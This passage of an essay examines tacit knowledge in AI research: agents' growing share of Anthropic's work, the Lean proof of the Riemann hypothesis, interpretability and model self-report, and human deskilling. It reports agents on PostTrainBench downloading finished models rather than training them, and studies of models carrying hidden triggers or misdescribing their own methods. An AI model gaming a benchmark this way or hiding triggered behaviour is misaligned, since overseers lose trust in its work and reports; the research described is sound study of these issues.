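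If an engineer had asked an agent to find out why Hugging Face's training run kept slowing down, for example, and then just approved the fix, that would presumably count as work the agent led. If the engineer had suspected the index and told the agent to test it, they would have been collaborating. By August Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. It had led under 1 per cent in February. A Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1 per cent for March and adds that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August.

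Claude was judging Claude's contribution and may have been too generous, but a steady bias couldn't explain such a large rise in half a year. The choice of tasks matters more for tacit knowledge. The tasks came from documents, so the estimate could easily miss a judgment that nobody recorded. If a senior researcher glanced at a proposal and silently dropped it, there would be no task to rate. Agents are least likely to pick up this kind of practice, so the true share may be lower.

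The estimate also doesn't show where the ability lies. An agent that leads a task may rely on knowledge in its weights, a colleague's instructions, or a script that does the difficult part.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, an outside organisation, interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A summary by Globaia adds that METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is reasonably consistent with Anthropic's figures, since the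 quarter of the work that agents lead need not include the most important parts.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of its most valuable knowledge could be written in a report, and rivals lack it because the company keeps it secret, so Collins would call it concealed knowledge.

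### Can tacit knowledge travel without people?

A model's abilities can be transferred much more easily than a person's. The Glasgow physicists needed two visits from a Russian colleague to measure the Q of sapphire. Training an American weapons designer takes about ten years, and the training has to start again with each new designer. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills 800 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 11 minutes. On the same hardware and software, the copy can do what the original could, including things that nobody has ever put into words.

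If tacit knowledge is ability that nobody has stated, it can now be passed on through models as well as people. People can use a model without meeting anyone from the laboratory that trained it, and neither group has to know what the model is doing right.

Some of the agents in *PostTrainBench* took advantage of this by downloading a company's finished version of the model instead of training their own. On average, those versions scored more than twice as high as the best agent's models. *PostTrainBench* counts the downloads as cheating because it tests whether agents can train a model. An agent that downloads a model that is good at mathematics has obtained that ability, but hasn't become any better at producing it. Similarly, Collins's imaginary machine could copy the Mona Lisa but couldn't paint a smile on a different face.

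Copying the agent's own weights, by contrast, would also copy its skill at training models, however good or bad, and the copy could use that skill on models the original had never seen. This goes well beyond what Collins's machine or an ordinary factory machine can do.

Collins could reply that nothing tacit has travelled, because he counts building a machine that does a task as making the knowledge explicit, and so the agent's ability became explicit once it was in the weights. But then the claim that tacit knowledge travels only with people is true by definition, because any knowledge that travels another way is counted as explicit. It also means that knowledge can be explicit even if nobody can state it. It seems clearer to say that the ability has moved, and that the people who receive the file have learned nothing from it.

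A model also has to learn a practice before copying its weights can pass that practice on. Where a program can score the result, as with the rebuilt video games, an agent can learn a good deal by trial and error. Elsewhere developers depend on records of what people did, or on people who correct the model. Turner's point about training applies here, because a model that people correct until its results are good enough may have picked up quite different habits from theirs. In that case the model has not quite acquired their knowledge but has found its own way of doing the job, which later copies reproduce exactly.

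One drawback of exact copies is that fifty copies of one model with the same notes will tend to make the same mistakes. Having them check one another may not reveal those mistakes, just as two pilots won't find an error by comparing speed markers that they both set from the wrong card. Weapons designers who learned their trade from different colleagues may catch one another's mistakes, because they will probably make somewhat different ones.

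On the other hand, a model's weights can be kept after people with the same knowledge have retired. The argument that people could uninvent nuclear weapons depended on almost everyone with the unwritten knowledge dying within about two generations. It would be much weaker if somebody had stored a model with a good designer's judgment, along with a machine that could still run it. The model's knowledge would be out of date, but designing an old weapon may not require much recent knowledge.

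### What still depends on the laboratory?

If a rival company got a copy of an agent's weights and nothing else, the agent could still write training code and would probably know most of the published tricks. But it would lack the original laboratory's skill files, notes, logs and software, and some of what it had learned about the old hardware might not apply to the rival's. For example, Hugging Face's first big slowdown happened because its data had overfilled a particular storage system. An agent that had learned about this only from Hugging Face's logs would have to find out for itself how the new company's machines go wrong.

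A laboratory could learn something about this from its own upgrades by recording which jobs get worse when a new model takes over an old one's files and notes. If the new model fails at a job that the old one did well with the same records, the missing practice was probably in the old model's weights, although the new model may also have failed because the harness suits it less well.

People still contribute knowledge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The likelier reason is that experts knew better what to ask for, though they may instead have brought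 it different jobs. Laser builders on their first visit often didn't know what to ask for.

Agents also seem to be getting better at deciding what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude did so 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is striking because a sense of what to try next has always seemed a likely example of knowledge that people can't write down. But the researcher may have gone wrong at many of these difficult points, which would make those choices fairly easy to improve on. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude had better judgment over a whole project.

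*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment, and put less weight on technical expertise and implementation skills. They apparently expect agents to take over implementation sooner than judgment.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Some of these decisions may require knowledge that agents don't have. Others are about who is in charge, and a company might want a person to make them even if an agent's judgment were just as good. An agent could learn from old records how much instability a laboratory used to accept in a training run. But how much the laboratory should accept in the next run depends on what it wants the model for and how much it is willing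 to spend, which the staff may not have decided yet.

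## Can what AI systems know be put in a form people understand?

Copying an agent's weights gives a laboratory a second agent with the same abilities, but it doesn't teach the staff anything. To learn what the agent knows, people need that knowledge in a form they can follow. Putting it in that form can be hard. A mathematical proof, for example, can include every step and still teach its readers very little.

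### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

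The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. No paper came with it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge thought he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, writes that only one of the roughly 175,000 files had comments.

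Nobody had to read all this to find out whether the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right theorem, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar checks at the University of Waterloo, which found no errors in any of the files.

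People did have to understand the statement of the hypothesis, because a Lean certificate guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. That statement is short, and experts had already vetted it. In general, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a statement may not mean what its reader thinks it means. For many other AI-written proofs, nobody has yet made the necessary checks systematically, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

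Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true as well as establish that it is. Granville quotes Aristotle's requirement that the premises of a demonstration be "explanatory of the conclusion". Someone could check any line of Alpöge's proof against the lines it depends on without learning why the hypothesis is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the proof formally verified but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It says the principles behind its prizes concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

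### What did the shorter version give readers?

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions.

| Version | Lines of code | Help for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million | Comments in one file |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 | Extensive notes and a guide |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 | Some comments |

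Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems never used. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8 per cent, and that the shortened version never compiled. Code that a proof uses can still be unnecessary if the same theorem can be proved more directly, so Sernau's team had to find more direct proofs.

The compact edition is much easier to check. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary 12-core computer can compile the compact one in an hour or two. Anyone studying the argument also has far less to search through. But the team evidently didn't think the shortest version was the clearest, since the edition they wrote for readers is about four times as long.

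Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate relies on Alpöge's statement that the original would fill 250,000 pages, which he had already admitted was a joke. Landymore gives the real figure as 60,000, which would reduce Jay's estimate to about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because compact code fits more into each line.

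### What do mathematicians understand so far?

The outline of the proof is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps that derive the hypothesis from that estimate.

Suppose that the zeta function had a zero with real part β greater than 1/2. That zero would make certain sums over the primes swing by about

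x^β

as x grows. The hard estimate says that, for any small ε, suitable combinations of such sums stay below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

over long ranges of x, and that these ranges occur as far out as anyone likes. If β were 0.6, we could choose ε = 0.01. The ceiling would then be x^0.59, and the swings would eventually break through it. So there can be no such zero. The relevant zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically around the line where the real part is 1/2, so there can't be any on the other side either.

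A reader who follows this knows how the estimate would prove the hypothesis, but not why the estimate is true. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the estimate, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. The guide can more easily point to the code for each part than explain the part itself.

Rubinstein reached much the same point by a different approach. He wrote a 265-page account of the proof for the zeta function with the help of three AI systems and released it as a working draft two days after the announcement. The draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the smaller estimates from published theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. So he could say quite precisely what the Lean code had to establish, and he was open about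 how much he still had to write up.

There is some reason to think mathematicians will get further. According to Jay, the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the original code. Most of the rest builds tools, many of them from mature theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Zador, who warns that he isn't a mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. If so, specialists probably already understand many of the pieces, and the new ideas lie in how the pieces fit together.

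### When people wrote the proof first

A month earlier, the company Axiom Math had released an even longer Lean proof, which people were much better placed to understand. It covers the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians had written the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the original proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

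The agents started with a plan based on the existing literature, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes a map of the proof with its source papers. A reader puzzled by the code can therefore consult an explanation written for people. Mathematicians also had an overview of the whole argument in a 350-page book by Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon, which Scientific American described in 2015 as the short version.

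But Axiom found mistakes in the written proof. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious. The worst affected a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) says that a proof from 1986 relied on a claim that certain constructions never lead outside a particular collection of groups. The claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon to get around the problem, using a new theorem and a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976.

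Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true. Group theorists had relied on it for forty years even though the argument for it was faulty. They may have been lucky, or their sense of how such groups behave may have been more reliable than what they had written down. Two of the people who could summarise the classification in a book could also help to repair it, which seems significant because repair is one of the better signs of understanding.

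Formalising a proof can improve its author's understanding too. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, finished an argument so complicated that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head. He asked Buzzard whether it could be formalised in Lean. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* says that the process forced Scholze to understand his argument more precisely.

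When Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, on the other hand, Buzzard said we learned nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already had a proof they understood. Buzzard did think we learned a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

### An AI's ideas in an ordinary paper

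People can also take an AI system's ideas and write the explanation themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an example in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had just posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For a network with m possible links, the method takes at most about

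c × m

steps, where c is a fixed number, so doubling the number of links at most roughly doubles the work. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s how to achieve this with random choices, but had not found a way without them.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from people. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. A reader of the Riemann proof would be glad if somebody had done the same for it. Simplifying an argument safely requires knowing which parts are essential, so they can probably answer questions about the method that they didn't think to cover in the paper.

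The division of work is sometimes less clear. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a different paper on spanning trees, credits its main ideas to discussions between its authors and an earlier version of Astra. The authors say they verified everything in the paper. A reader can't tell from such a note who understood what during the discussions, although this matters less once people have checked the argument and can explain it.

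### How does a language model add?

Alpöge's proof at least consists of statements, whereas a model's weights are just numbers, and people can't identify an ability by reading them. They can instead study what happens inside the model as it works, or ask the model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic approximated part of the workings of one Claude model with simpler components called features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of input. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer, and tested some of these links by suppressing features in the original model.

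When the model added 36 and 59, it worked along two main paths at once. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

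This explains addition well but does not accurately describe what the model did. The researchers plausibly suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written but had to find its own way of doing it quickly, and that its training did not require the explanation to match the method.

The researchers said the tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Addition is also an easy case, because people already know the right answer and several ways to reach it.

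### Can models describe what training did to them?

People have similar trouble explaining their own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), whose title plays on Polanyi's slogan, reports that shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked for a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory instead of observing its cause, and the model seems to have done much the same when it described carrying the 1.

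Models can do better at describing how they tend to behave. For *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. A model that had learned to pick the riskier of two options later described itself as fond of risk. Another, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure. Some models had learned to behave differently when a particular trigger appeared. They could sometimes report that they had such a habit, but usually couldn't name the trigger.

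A person can likewise know that she is impatient without knowing what makes her so. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to the cause in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to choose between options, such as two flats, by scoring each one as

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the flat, such as how much light it gets or how quiet it is, and each w is the importance of that feature. The researchers picked the values of w at random and never showed them to the models, which learned them only from examples of choices. The models could then report the values fairly accurately, and further training made their reports better.

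The models might have inferred these values from a pattern in a few hypothetical choices, as an outsider could. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by comparing models' predictions about themselves with those of a second model trained on their behaviour. The models predicted their own answers better than the second model did, but only on simple tasks. It seems fair to treat a model's account of itself as a useful lead, like a veteran engineer's, and to check it against what the model does.

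### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The chess program AlphaZero can't explain its moves. Given only the rules, it became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to pass some of its knowledge to people.

They worked with AlphaZero's activations, the long lists of numbers that its network computes for each position. They treated a concept as another list of numbers, v, that separates the positions AlphaZero aims for from those it avoids:

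v · a(chosen) > v · a(rejected)

where a stands for the activations. This method yields far more candidates than anyone could study, and many of them would be useless to a player. The researchers therefore filtered them in two ways.

1. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then gave it new positions of the same kind. They kept the concept only if the weaker version had learned to choose the stronger one's moves.
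2. They compared AlphaZero's games with games between people, and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better. These were more likely to be new to human players.

Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, along with the lines of play it had calculated, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

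The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. The players may have improved because they learned how AlphaZero tends to play in general, or because they had warmed up. The scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show whether the players won more games afterward. Still, players at this level have studied chess since childhood, and it would be surprising if a short session of ordinary practice helped all four.

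The list v records a concept exactly, but a chess player can't understand it. The researchers used the list to choose good examples and left the players to work out what the examples had in common, without telling them in words what the concepts were.

### Could a model do the teaching?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can talk to the people it teaches. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a model should build up a picture of what a person already believes and use it to decide what to explain. This is meant to solve the problem of mismatched salience, which the laser builders faced when their hosts, as often happened, didn't know what they needed to hear. They recognise that a deceptive model would make a bad teacher. Even an honest model, asked how it adds, might explain the method taught in school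 instead of the one it uses.

Another approach from 2025 lets people check a model's explanation of what it has learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a model a new word for a kind of answer, such as a flattering one, without changing the rest of the model. They asked the model what the word meant, then replaced the word with that definition in a fresh prompt. If the definition produced the same kind of answer, it had captured at least part of what the model had learned.

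Some definitions passed this test although they made little sense to people. They contained words that seemed unrelated to the behaviour but had the same effect on the model. So a description in plain English can work for a model without helping a person understand the behaviour.

### Explicit in which sense?

Collins's four ways of making knowledge explicit give different verdicts on these cases. (He describes explanation in terms of cause and effect, so for mathematics the table counts the reasons why a theorem is true.)

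| Case | Elaboration: a longer record | Transformation: a form the reader can interpret | Mechanization: a machine does the task | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | Yes, down to every step | For proof checkers, and partly for people | Yes, programs check it | Only in outline so far |
| Classification of simple groups | Yes | Yes, with the original papers | Yes, programs check it | Yes, mainly in the papers and the book |
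| Khanna, Putterman and Song's method | Yes | Yes | A computer could run it | Yes |
| The model's addition | Yes, when researchers trace it | Partly | Yes | Partly, by researchers and not by the model |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Yes, as examples | As chess positions, not as words | Yes | Hardly at all |

AlphaZero's concepts are the hardest to place in the scheme. They are explicit by Collins's general definition, because diagrams of chess positions were apparently enough to pass them on. But the grandmasters learned them by example, somewhat as apprentices in a Japanese pottery learn by watching the master. A pupil who asks one of these grandmasters why a move is good may still not get a full answer.

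## What do people still understand when AI agents do the work?

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves because they already knew so much chess, which they had learned mainly by playing. Engineers at AI laboratories also learned their trade largely by doing it, but agents now do a growing share of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Experienced staff may therefore get out of practice, and newcomers may never get any.

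### How delegation could interrupt the passing on of skill

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. One said that people who track down a difficult fault by hand read a lot of code that turns out not to matter, and incidentally build up a picture of how the whole system works. Claude can take people straight to the fault, so they learn less along the way. When Hugging Face's team thought SmolLM3's loss looked too noisy, they remembered a bug from years earlier. They might not have had that memory if an agent had fixed the earlier bug.

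Some people also ask their colleagues less. One employee said 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. This helps with anything Claude can explain, but not with what only the senior engineer knows, and junior staff may not realise there is anything to ask about. A colleague who hears a slightly odd question can sometimes tell that the person asking has missed something else.

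Senior people increasingly review work they no longer do themselves. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, saying he had not edited a line of code by hand since November, though he still checked the code. He can draw on years of writing code, but his successors may not have that experience. Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may weaken those skills. One security engineer recalled Claude proposing something clever but dangerous, which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

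About half of the staff surveyed reported no change in how they worked with their colleagues. The answers weren't anonymous, and keen users of Claude may have been more likely to reply. But this is the only one of these studies to come from inside an AI laboratory, and agents have taken on much more of the work since the survey.

When learners use AI, their teachers may also teach less. Google Summer of Code pairs newcomers with experienced volunteers on open-source software projects, and some newcomers later become mentors. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, analysed 194 replies on the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers. Mentors can no longer use the code newcomers submit to judge what they understand. They now spend more time checking and less time teaching, and one organisation has left the programme because it couldn't keep up.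 Some code reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they had stopped writing long educational comments on changes that looked like unedited AI output. Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, who may have learned more than their mentors could see.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

One Anthropic engineer admitted to getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if needed. That may well be true, but a new colleague who has always worked with agents never acquired those skills and so can't recover them. If nobody in a laboratory acquires a skill, it also can't be taught there.

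The best evidence about loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The table shows how often doctors found at least one growth.

| Study | Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
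| Norway | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(The Polish study counted adenomas, a type of growth that can turn into cancer. The Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates aren't directly comparable.)

The Polish figures come from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The study compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. A drop of 6 percentage points in three months is alarming, but the patients and the season may have differed between the two periods.

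Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant loss or gain among either experienced or inexperienced doctors once the AI was gone, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, a rise to about 31 per cent, or anything in between. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

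Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may come from a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. AI also hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so perhaps they had never come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years.

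These results probably apply best to tasks such as watching a loss curve for signs of trouble. But the doctors still performed every procedure themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. An engineer who hands a whole task to an agent gives up much more practice than the doctors did.

### Do learners acquire the skill in the first place?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment through an Anthropic research programme. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

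The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and wasn't significantly faster. Anthropic gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer in the AI group ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three in the other group, which fits the idea that people learn from failures.

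Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.

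This experiment is more relevant than most because learning a new library is ordinary work at an AI laboratory. But the programmers were told to finish as fast as possible and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. The experiment also had no group helped by a human expert, and people might learn just as little when a colleague writes the code.

In another experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT did better on the task (89 per cent against 69) but remembered less of the content straight afterwards (41 against 53). Two days later the scores were 39 and 52. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the students with ChatGPT remembered less mostly because they had learned less in the first place.

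People can also have a general skill and still not understand a particular program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students who used the agent built better games but correctly answered far fewer questions about their own code. They did slightly better when they had to extend the game without the agent, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

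In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code by planting faults in it. Each participant wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot, then looked for faults in both and in a third piece they had never seen.

| Code | Time to write | Planted faults found | Time spent searching |
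|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Unseen | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who used AI spent about ten minutes less writing code and half a minute more searching it. That tradeoff seems good, but each piece of code was a single function, and they searched it in the same session. The tradeoff is harder to predict for a laboratory's training code a year later, when an agent has written most of it.

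### Studies that found no harm

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a school trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 mathematics students an ordinary chatbot, a guided AI tutor or neither. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot's users scored 17 per cent worse than students who had used neither tool. The tutor, which encouraged students to work on the problem instead of giving them the answer, did not have this effect. Tsipursky also mentions a study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI.

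*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted generally improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite contests. Among newer users who reached one such contest, which forbids AI, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results. The contest may select people who use AI to learn more rather than to avoid learning. AI laboratories also select their staff carefully, so their engineers may be more like the contestants than like the average user.

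The code may also be good. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, found no reliable evidence that developers took more or less time to change somebody else's code when it had been written with AI than when it hadn't. This fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that the agent produced good code whose owners didn't understand it.

Better evidence will be hard to get from existing data. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), datasets with millions of observations of AI use rarely show what people learned, and experiments that measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants.

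### Does it matter?

Few programmers could write a compiler, and few biologists could build a PCR machine, but they can still do their work. Several of Anthropic's engineers made this argument about coding. One was glad to have learned how to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data, but was happy to let modern programming languages handle them. Another said people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will one day go back to the way it was, and doubted it would.

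The usual reply is that compilers are stable and that some specialists still understand them. A compiler follows published rules, and somebody can find out why it made a mistake, so programmers who use one are relying on other people's understanding. An agent may do the same job differently tomorrow, its developers may replace it within months, and nobody can explain most of what happens inside it. For much of what an agent does, its users may therefore have nobody else's understanding to rely on.

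This reply is good, but it doesn't apply everywhere. Where a program can check the result, as with a Lean proof, it hardly matters how the agent reached it. Much of model training has no such check. For example, somebody had to suspect that Marin's low score on school mathematics was misleading before anyone could look for the cause. Other agents could raise such suspicions, but people would still have to decide when to believe them.

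Not every engineer needs to keep every skill. Only a few specialists need to understand compilers in depth, and a laboratory could likewise keep a few people who can still train a model without AI agents. They would need regular practice with real failures. Otherwise, like weapons designers who trained without testing, they could remain confident even as their judgement declined.

### How could a laboratory keep or test understanding?

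Checking whether people understand something is easier than maintaining their understanding, and most of the evidence concerns checking.

| Practice | Does it show who understands? | Does it keep people's understanding alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted faults | Yes, in a small experiment | Only proposed |
| Extending or rebuilding work without an agent | Partly, since good code also helps | Only proposed |
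| Explaining a change to a reviewer | Mentors think so | Only proposed |
| AI that guides instead of answering | Not its purpose | It avoided harm in one school trial |

An easy way to check whether contributors understand the code they submit is to ask them to explain it. One mentor in Xing and colleagues' study asks contributors why they did something a particular way and how they checked it. This works whether or not AI wrote the code, and the conversation can teach the newcomer something. But another mentor who asked contributors for their reasons got an AI-written reply, so it is better to ask in person. Some organisations also have applicants write code while a mentor watches.

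In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, about 60 per cent of respondents said that when reviewing changes they look for safeguards such as a human reason for the change or a person who will own it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that they put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes. Some organisations have made formal rules. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the Linux kernel project doesn't let AI agents sign off contributions, and Amazon required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems during a 90-day safety drive. Signing off a change shows who is responsible for it, but doesn't show that they understand it.

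Reading the agent's changes carefully may help a little. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent for those who let the edits through automatically. Each group had only six or seven students, though, and the careful ones already knew more. Even the careful students did worse than the average student who had used the chatbot.

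Other suggestions rest mostly on common sense. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to maintain their skills. The head of the Claude Code team wanted every new manager to start with engineering work, according to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before asking an agent and to predict what might fail. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes that agents help developers learn as they work. Some AI products already have learning modes, but *Vibe Coding* reports that nobody has evaluated whether they close the gap in understanding.

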